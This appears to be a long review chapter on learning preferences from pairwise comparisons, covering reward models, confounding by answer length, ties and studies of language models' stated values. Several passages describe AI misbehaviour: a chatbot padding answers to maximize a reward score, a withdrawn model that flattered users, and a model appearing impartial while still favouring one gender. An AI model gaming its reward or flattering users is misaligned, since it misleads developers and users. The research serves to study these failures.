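The model scores Y above X and predicts that X will win 42% of their comparisons, although X wins 60%. Without Z in the data, X would have scored higher than Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count. The 60 judges who like X best could give it the highest score by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's average to 40%.

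The scores also don't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and find the information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while the other 20% value it at 10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include the information. But an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with an answer that leaves it out, so it gets the lower score.

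Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how options rank by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, because a choice records which option someone prefers but not by how much. The recovered ranking is correct when the hidden context affects every option in the same random way, as ordinary noise does. They also caution that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, so a higher average value is not automatically the better goal.

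### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, each answer has a mean score m and a variance v, and

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that people disagree about gets a large variance. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

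Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset of chatbot answers, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The models did not receive information about which criterion applied to each comparison. To detect the conflict, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than disagreement about the same answer. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

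They also measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The distributional results below are for the version with a fixed set of scores.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
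| standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| distributional, both, ordinary scoring | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| distributional, both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. This penalizes answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other, such as helpful answers to harmful requests. The improvement came from this rule, since without it the distributional model did worse than the standard one. But cautious scoring does not solve disagreement in general. Users also disagree about the Pell Grant information, so the same rule could suppress it. The variance can alert developers to such cases, but they still have to find out who disagrees and decide whose preference should count.

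### Choosing the best of three

The formula for the mean-and-variance version adds the two variances, which assumes that people's scores for the two answers are uncorrelated. But someone who likes one long answer will probably like other long answers too. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise win rates cannot reveal these correlations, however many comparisons a developer collects.

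Suppose two populations of judges compare the same three answers, two long and one short. In the first population, a judge's score for one answer is unrelated to their scores for the others, and all three answers have the same average score. In the second, half the judges prefer either long answer to the short one, the other half prefer the short one to either long answer, and each half is evenly split between the two long answers.

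| | Unrelated scores | Divided over length |
|---|---|---|
| either answer in any pair | 50% | 50% |
| first long answer is best of three | 33% | 25% |
| second long answer is best of three | 33% | 25% |
| short answer is best of three | 33% | 50% |

Every pair is a tie in both populations, so pairwise data cannot distinguish them. When judges see all three answers at once, the two long ones split the votes of the people who like length, and the short one wins half the time. An ordinary logit fitted to the pairs would predict that each answer wins a third of the time in both populations.

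Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove in general that when scores follow a joint normal distribution, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. Choices of the best of three options determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and unit of the scale. In tests on several real datasets, modeling the correlations improved predictions of individual preferences.

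The proof applies when only the overall win rate of each pair is known, not which judge made which choice. If one judge compares all three pairs and answers consistently, the answers give a full ranking, including that judge's best of three. Developers who keep an anonymous identifier for each judge, and have the same judge compare related options, can therefore recover some of this information from ordinary pairs. The identifiers also let them fit mixed and latent-class models.

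## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

In a conjoint experiment, the researcher randomizes attributes such as each answer's length and accuracy. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between ordinary chatbot answers, whose attributes are not randomized. The weights in the model can therefore be misattributed in all the ways a conjoint experiment is designed to prevent.

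### How the comparisons arise

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the usual way of collecting preference data as opportunistic. A user types a question, a system produces two answers, and the user picks one. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, collects votes this way and also allows ties. Other projects pay annotators or ask for ratings, which developers can convert into pairwise comparisons.

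Length, formatting, tone and correctness vary together in these data, partly because of what answers contain. A complete answer usually needs more words, so short, complete answers are rare. Questions about work tend to get formal replies. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, scores for truthfulness and following instructions have a correlation of 0.63.

Chatbots also have habits that occur together. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one on Chatbot Arena and the other released to the public. An AI annotator labeled which answer in each pair was more verbose, more enthusiastic, and so on. The paper's *strength* measure is in effect the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of a trait minus the share in which it showed less. It was 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for enthusiasm.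 The Arena version must therefore have shown more of all three traits in at least 88% of pairs, and a vote for it could have been a vote for any of them.

### Reading off the implicit weights

A reward model's *implicit weight* on an attribute is the change in its score when that attribute changes and the rest of the answer stays the same. An analyst has to estimate this weight from the model's scores.

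One method is to label the features of each answer and regress either the reward model's scores or people's choices on them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with the choices of people who compared two chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had access to personal information about them for only one of the answers. The regression used 12 features and 291 clear preferences. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in headings added 0.65 to the log-odds of choosing an answer, which nearly doubles the odds. The figure was 0.57 for relative length and 0.39 for the relevance of the personal information. As in any such regression, the weight on headings may include the effect of a feature that was left out.

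One way to check a reward model's attribute weights is to edit an answer so that only one attribute changes, then score both versions. If padding the answer raises its score by 0.5, the model predicts that 62% of judges would choose the padded version. If only 40% of people shown the same two versions choose the padded one, the model's weight on length is misattributed.

Edits that change only one attribute are hard to make, because halving an answer usually removes information as well as words. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in CLAIR, a method that creates pairs through minimal edits, the intended and actual differences between paired answers overlapped by only 43%.

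It is easier to edit the input that accompanies the answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with and without the user's personal information in its input. With the information, the model scored the personalized answer higher in 81% of pairs, although users preferred that answer in only 45%. Without it, the model scored the other answer higher more often. The answers were identical in both tests, so the model was evidently raising scores for matching personal details, even though users often did not want that match.

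### Length in the PRISM ratings

The most detailed regression of this kind is in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026), which uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM's 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes of AI answers were to them, including factuality, helpfulness, safety and creativity. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four chatbots answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these ratings.

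Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated 12 features from the text of each answer. They designed seven to approximate the attributes in the survey, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. The other five were features that the survey had never mentioned: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. Their model was

rating = conversation effect + sum of weight × feature + chatbot effect + position effect + error

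The conversation effect removes everything common to the answers to the same prompt, including how generous the rater is. The chatbot effect removes each chatbot's average advantage. The table shows some of the weights.

| Feature | In the survey? | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| length | no | +5.56 |
| relevance to the prompt | yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| refusals and disclaimers | no | −2.14 |
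| lists and headings | no | +1.93 |
| coherence | yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| cautionary phrases | yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, or about a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven meant to represent the survey.

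Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from a single chatbot. The weights from the opening answers predicted which one they preferred in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs (standard error 0.4 points), compared with 50% by chance. The weights therefore carry over to new choices, but they don't explain most of what decides between two similar answers. Length still raised ratings in these pairs, but by only 1.84 points.

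Participants' stated priorities barely predicted these weights. People who considered an attribute more important gave its text measure only 0.09 points more weight on average (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). However, they gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. The survey answers were therefore meaningful, and the text measures seem to have missed much of what people meant. For example, the factuality measure counted numbers and capitalized words and was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer, although they found longer answers more factual.

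Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had earlier asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, and those who had asked for longer or more detailed answers gave it more.

People also differed in how they weighted length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation across people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost uncorrelated, so the data are not enough to identify these people. Adding personal information to the prediction model improved its accuracy on new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without any personal information improved it by 1.11 points.

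### What the PRISM weights can be attributed to

The design supports the fairly strong descriptive claim that longer answers got higher ratings when the same person judged answers to the same prompt. The chatbot's identity, the position on the screen and the other 11 features don't account for this.

This result does not show that people like length, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct or complete. Participants may have rewarded facts that longer answers contained. The link with earlier requests is the best evidence that part of the weight concerns length itself. That evidence is ambiguous, though, because the analysis counted requests for more detail, which are requests for content, as requests for length.

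The range of answer lengths also matters. The median answer in PRISM had 57 words, and the dataset capped answer length. A preference for 100 words over 50 is weak evidence of whether people want 2,000 words instead of 1,000. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment that varies concrete features and independently assessed attributes separately, as conjoint researchers do.

### The same traits in other datasets

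Findeis and colleagues found similar patterns in three collections of human feedback. They compared people's votes with the AI annotator's labels, so a strength of 0.16 for verbosity means that wins for the answer labeled more verbose exceeded its losses by 16% of all pairs. In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Conciseness had a strength of −0.09. In PRISM, people also favored verbose, confident and correct answers but preferred a more polite and less casual tone than Arena visitors did.

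The agreement makes it unlikely that the association with length is a quirk of one dataset. But the confounding remains, because chatbots with similar habits wrote the answers in all three datasets. The PRISM regression holds other features constant, but Findeis and colleagues measure each trait separately, so the strength they report for correctness may include some of the effect of length, and vice versa. They state that calling a trait "encouraged" means only that it correlates with people's choices.

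Their third dataset, MultiPref, allows a comparison between annotators who judged the same answers:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| more bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

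Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may follow simpler rules than experts. That is plausible, but the experts' figures are lower than the non-experts' by a similar proportion for most traits, between 6% and 16%. Noisier choices or more attention to qualities outside the list would lower all the figures in the same way, so the gap does not establish that experts care less about length. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo are a warning to developers who replace human annotators with AI, since its choices followed all four surface traits more closely than people's did.

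### Confounding by the user's own aims

So far, the confounding has been between features of the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identify another source, the person who writes the prompt. They borrow a framework from medical statistics in which each patient has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and only one of them is ever observed. Here, the treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the person's choice. To predict choices about pairs that a person has not seen, the analyst needs these conditions:

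- The recorded choice is the one the person would make about that pair.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a person sees and which answers they prefer.
- Every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing. With people who have different aims, this must hold for each aim, a condition known as *overlap*.

The condition about unrecorded influences easily fails when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Suppose experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and patients choose it 20% of the time. If experts ask 90% of the niche questions and patients ask the rest, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons on those questions. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score technical answers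 highly for everyone, including the patients, who would mostly choose the plain answer to the same questions.

Assigning prompts at random would remove this confounding, but the pooled choices would still combine people with different aims, which leads to the Borda ranking. Without random assignment, the developer has to record each person's aim and make sure that every aim occurs with every type of prompt.

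Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the need for overlap in two experiments. In the first, they labeled pairs from UltraFeedback with a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following a weight of 3/4. They trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two attributes were correlated to different degrees. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

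| Correlation in training | Correct, same correlation | Correct, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar pairs would see accuracy fall by less than two points across the whole table and might not notice a problem. Accuracy on the other pairs falls about four times as much. The correlation in the third row is close to that in the full dataset.

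The second experiment used the dataset of helpful and harmless answers that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used to study hidden context. In the original data, annotators who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. An expanded version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which of two answers to a provocative prompt is more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models the aim (helpfulness or harmlessness) for each pair and varied how often it matched the type of prompt.

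When the two always matched in training, all three model designs scored just below 55% accuracy on mismatched pairs. Including some mismatched pairs in training improved all three. The model that processed all answers the same way and then used a separate output for each aim beat the one that received the aim as an extra input. Adding a penalty that discouraged the shared part of the network from encoding the aim helped most when confounding was strong. The better designs therefore still needed at least a few mismatched pairs in training. The problem will be harder in practice because few datasets record what the user was trying to do.

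### Attaching reasons to comparisons

Asking people why they chose as they did can also separate confounded attributes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every training example, a reward model can fit the choices perfectly by responding to color. The explanation "because it is larger" distinguishes size from color as the reason for the choice.

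Their method converts the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behavior, then splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to predict the choice. In the stricter version, training also pushes the remainders of the two options toward equal scores, so that color can't account for the preference.

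One study trained reward models on simulated tasks in which color always matched size, then swapped the colors. The table shows how often each model, after training on two tasks, scored the correct behavior higher on the picking task.

| | Colors as in training | Colors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| standard model, numerical input | 95% | 60% |
| with reasons, numerical input | 99% | 82% |
| standard model, camera images | 87% | 17% |
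| with reasons, camera images | 98% | 71% |

With camera images, the standard model was wrong far more often than chance after the swap because it had learned to rely on the color. Training with reasons corrected most of these errors. Reasons still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. In that case, accuracy on the swapped picking task with numerical input was 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons. In one of the four tasks in a larger test, however, the standard model did slightly better than the strict version.

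These reasons came from a program that knew the right answer. People's explanations of their choices between chatbot answers are a less reliable guide to concrete features such as length. In PRISM, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the reasons participants gave closely followed how they perceived the chosen answer (a standardized association of 0.55) but hardly followed differences in length (0.045 before accounting for perceptions). Someone who responds to length may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative. A reward model trained on that reason could still learn to treat long answers as informative.

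### Building pairs around one criterion

Wang and colleagues address the same problem by constructing the pairs. They start with an explicit criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and have a language model write questions where that criterion might matter. Several models together write 20 answers to each question. One AI judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and a second judge, which does not see the criterion, scores the answer's overall quality.

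Two filters follow. The first keeps a question only if answers that meet the criterion also get higher overall scores, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller gap suggests that the criterion is irrelevant to the question, and a larger one that the comparison is trivial or the estimate unreliable. The second filter examines each pair with an *attribution ratio*:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the quality gap

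A pair with a criterion gap of 3 points and a quality gap of 6 has a ratio of 0.5, which is below the cutoff of 0.6. Something other than the criterion probably accounts for much of the difference in quality.

Wang and colleagues used the surviving pairs for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They compared 20,000 of their pairs with 35,000 human-annotated pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, using an open model with 8 billion parameters.

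| Benchmark | Before training | Human-annotated pairs | Criterion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended questions) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

The filters contributed to these results. Without the attribution ratio, the IFBench score fell from 35.0 to 31.3, and removing the first filter as well lowered it to 28.7. Training on random pairs from the same pool of answers gave a score of 29.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

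The ratio is also a weaker guarantee than randomization. If one answer cites its sources and is much longer than the other, the criterion gap might be 4 points and length alone might create a quality gap of 4 points. The ratio would be 1, the best possible value. The first filter can't rule this out either if answers with citations tend to be longer. Both judges were the same language model with different instructions, so they may share a bias toward length. The benchmarks show that the selected pairs make good training data, but not that the trained model gives less weight to confounded features, which edited pairs could test directly.

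### Ties in preference data

Reward models usually learn only from decisive votes, not ties. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, counted the ties in Chatbot Arena among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across closely matched pairs, where the winner got no more than 60% of the decisive votes.

Dropping these ties makes the differences between models look larger. Lee measures the *margin*, which is the winner's share of the votes minus 50%. If a fraction t of the votes are ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each side multiplies the margin by 1 − t. With 21.1% ties, a 60% share of the decisive votes becomes 57.9%, and the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.32. In Lee's data, the margin at the 10th percentile, where models were hard to separate, was 13.3 points without ties and 10.5 with ties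 as half-votes. The number of votes needed to detect such a difference reliably rose from 186 to 300. When Lee counted every tie against the same model in a pair, the margin was 9.3 points and 385 votes were needed.

The kidney study showed that neither dropping ties nor splitting them is always right. The choice between them affects attribute weights as well as model rankings.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 judgments, including 148 ties, but fitted its weights only to the 291 clear preferences. It left out slight preferences because they were less consistent. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 74% of the time if their preference had been strong, but only 59% if it had been slight. The resulting weights describe what matters when people feel strongly, and may overstate how much headings and length matter in an ordinary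 comparison.

Training can include ties instead of forcing every comparison to have a winner. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no term for ties, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trained a reward model for generated video, reports that models trained with this loss often give tied pairs sizeable score gaps. With a loss that includes ties, the gaps cluster near zero while clear wins keep large margins. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences, and proposed a correction. Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to DPO. In translation and summarization, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the trained system worse, but the adapted versions could use the same pairs without getting worse. They also became better at distinguishing ties from clear preferences.

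Allowing ties does not remove confounding, since a tie between two answers that differ in both length and accuracy does not separate the weight of length from the weight of accuracy. A tie is most useful when the answers differ in only one attribute, because it is then direct evidence that the attribute has little weight.

### When the score becomes the goal

A misattributed weight can be useful while the attributes stay correlated. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are accurate, half are long, and 90% of the long ones are accurate. A reward model that responds only to length gives long answers 2.5 points and short ones zero. If the developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, users will nearly always get a long answer, and accuracy will rise from 50% to about 90%.

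If the developer instead trains the chatbot to maximize the score, the chatbot can pad every answer. All answers then get the full 2.5 points, the highest possible average, but only half are accurate. The reward model's weights have not changed, but training has removed the correlation that made them useful, and the developer can't tell this from the score.

Hwang and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. After they swapped the colors, robots trained on the standard models' scores succeeded less often than robots trained with the reason-based rewards, most clearly in picking and pulling.

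Language models can drift in a similar way over repeated rounds of training. In *online preference learning*, a model writes new answers, an automatic scorer picks the better ones, and the model trains on them before the next round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity, conciseness or tone, had decided each preference. With two existing methods, the mix of features moved further from the mix in the original human data each round. A feature slightly favored at the start could become dominant even though nobody had asked for more of it.

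Their remedy assigns features to new prompts in the same proportions as in the human data and instructs the model to write accordingly. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, this raised the win rate by 7.66 points over the starting model, 2.11 points more than a standard online method did. It also reduced the growth in length, although Kim and colleagues had not designed it for that. Because the method preserves the original proportions, it also preserves any errors in the original weights, for example if people chose long answers for their accuracy and GPT-4o attributed those choices to style.

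Evidence from released products is less controlled. An updated version of Findeis and colleagues' paper lists a ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users excessively, and later OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins after flawed personality training. The verbose, heavily formatted Maverick version on Chatbot Arena had more of the two traits that Arena votes favored most. Training for votes would produce this result, but comparing finished models cannot establish why they differ.

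New human judgments are the most direct protection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) recommended updating preference models as the trained system improves, so that they stay accurate on its current answers. In the padding example, the first new batch would contain long inaccurate answers. If judges reject them, the updated reward model can no longer fit the data with length alone. The developer can get the same information before training, at lower cost, by asking people to compare a few hundred padded, inaccurate answers with short, accurate ones.

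## Inferring the values of language models from forced choices

Researchers also give forced choices to language models and treat the answers as evidence of the models' values. A model can judge thousands of pairs without fatigue, and if each question starts a new conversation, it has no memory of its earlier picks. But its answers can depend on the order of the options and on wording, and its training may have taught it what kind of answer people expect.

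### Utility Engineering

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They described the two options as "observations about the state of the world", asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each order. They then used the combined answers to estimate an average utility and a variance for every outcome, with the same formula as the mean-and-variance reward model.

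They then measured how coherent the choices were. Larger models more often picked the same outcome when the order of the two options was swapped. Cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model repeating scattered biases from its training data would not produce such a consistent ranking. They also found that the larger the model, the closer the value it gave a lottery was to the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. They could predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude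 that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

This is good evidence that the answers are not random, but weaker evidence about what the models value. Larger models also understand text better, so part of the trend may come from misreading fewer descriptions. A coherent ranking can also contain a misattributed weight. For example, if a model always chose between otherwise equal countries by alphabetical order, its choices would contain no cycles and a utility model would fit them perfectly.

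The most widely discussed results are *exchange rates* between lives. For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two groups have the same slope a, then N₁ lives in the first group are worth as much as N₂ in the second when

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a).

Under this method, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and that one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. They also implied that the model's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

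An exchange rate, like other ratios of weights, does not depend on the overall scale of the weights (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, 2026), but it is very sensitive to the slope. If the utilities of two groups differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is about 3 to 1 with a slope of 1 and 10 to 1 with a slope of 0.5. A model that responds only weakly to the number of lives will therefore appear to have extreme views about nationality.

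### Adding "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on the forced format. They asked about every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis, in both orders. With a four-point scale that had no neutral answer, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. With a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so every country received the same score.

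The result resembles what Bigman and Gray found when they let people ask for men and women to be treated equally. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers come largely from the question format and do not reveal a stable preference. They acknowledge that they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not directly test the ten-to-one figure. GPT-4o may also have learned to call all lives equal while still favoring some countries in other situations.

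In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied neutral answers in 24 models. They measured *stated preferences* by asking a model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, it considers more important. They measured *revealed preferences* by the actions the model chose in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model.

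The match between the two rankings of values depended on how neutral answers were treated. When both the stated questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the match varied widely between models, and the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the stated questions allowed neutral answers and the analysts excluded those answers. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

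The improvement suggests that forced answers to the abstract questions contained a lot of noise. It also suggests that forced choices in the dilemmas are not just noise, because they agreed with the preferences models stated when they could have stayed neutral. The collapse in the last version is harder to interpret, because a low correlation may reflect missing data as well as a lack of stable preferences. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them takes a side on only 12, too few to connect all 16 values in one ranking.

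### Neutral answers in bias tests

Tests for social bias provide some evidence that neutral answers can hide a preference. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models to choose between two people or sentences without enough information to justify either answer. For example, a prompt might ask whether a school should hire Mary or James as a math teacher. The researchers measured the *parity gap*, which is the share of choices that favor one group minus the share that favor the other. They then added the option "Prefer not to answer" and calculated the gap from the remaining choices.

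They report that the neutral option rarely moved the gap by more than five percentage points. However, their detailed results for gender show a shift of at least five points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test.

| Test | What the model chooses | Neutral answers, range across models | Models whose gap shifted by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | the odder of two sentences | 0.4% to 20% | 1 of 10 |
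| RedditBias | the odder of two sentences | 0.5% to 44% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | who probably wrote a toxic sentence | 0% to 84% | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | who should receive a benefit | 38% to 98% | 6 of 10 |
| BBQ | who fits a description in an ambiguous story | 81% to 99.7% | 9 of 10 |

The neutral option made the least difference where models rarely used it. All nine large shifts on BBQ were reductions. The scoring may account for part of these reductions, because it counts a question with only neutral answers as perfectly balanced.

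Of the five tests, DiscrimEvalGen comes closest to measuring a preference about how to treat people. On this test, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 77 points in favor of women when it had to choose. When it was also given a neutral option, the gap was 33 points and 92% of its answers were neutral, so at most 8% of all its answers favored women.

A different result makes a stronger case for a hidden preference. When Marcuzzi and colleagues told the same model to answer at random, its gap on DiscrimEvalGen was still 72 points. A model can therefore appear to follow an instruction to be impartial without being impartial. Gender need not have a large weight when other attributes matter, however. In most of the tests, the gaps were small when the prompt asked about one person at a time, and the difference between the two formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to answer. Both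 results would be expected if gender acted as a tie-breaker.

Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. It increased Llama-3.1-70B's forced gap on DiscrimEvalGen from 24 points to 77, and the models' choices became more consistent across wordings of the same prompt.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

If models had a general habit of giving neutral answers, they should also use a coin flip when one is available. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' study of human indecision.

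People often chose to flip a coin, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, chose the coin flip more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. GPT-4o, one of the nine models, almost always chose one of the patients, even though it had chosen "No preference" for every pair of countries. It might have learned to be neutral only about nationality, or it might treat a patient's drinking as relevant to who gets a kidney and nationality as irrelevant to the value of a life. The two studies also used different prompts and answer scales, so the topic may not be the only cause of the difference.

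The models' forced choices were also more uniform than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the rate for the models compared ranged from 0.2% to 6%. Some of this difference is expected, because Dickerson and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. They consider this comparison appropriate when a single system advises everyone.

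Models' choices mostly matched people's in giving priority to younger patients and lighter drinkers. When attributes conflicted, people tended to decide by age, while many models decided by drinking habits. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. The ratio of two attribute weights is meaningless for these models, as it is for a person who follows a lexicographic rule.

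Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, but afterward a substantial share of their answers were undecided. However, more than 60% of the undecided answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. Training can thus make a model express indecision without teaching it when people are undecided, so the frequency of neutral answers is weak evidence about the preferences behind them.

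### Changing one quantity at a time

A model that prefers one outcome to another should normally keep that preference when the first outcome improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), using descriptions from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each description, changing one desirable or undesirable quality step by step, and kept 100 of these sets, or "ladders", after checking them. The models compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose the ladder's version over the statement less often as the versions became more desirable.

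Pass rates averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Their direct judgments of which version was better therefore often failed to carry over to comparisons with other outcomes.

Coherence did not consistently increase with model size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. Reasoning raised these rates to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones.

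The pass rate is harsh in one respect, because it counts even a tiny dip as a failure. If the true chance of choosing a ladder rose from 50% to 60% between two steps, 20 independent answers to each would show a dip about one time in five. The experiment used a setting that removes most randomness from the models' answers, so chance probably causes fewer dips than that. But the lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 not yet trained to follow instructions, which the researchers scored with continuous probabilities that show even the smallest dip. A curve that moves in only one direction fitted this version's results almost perfectly.

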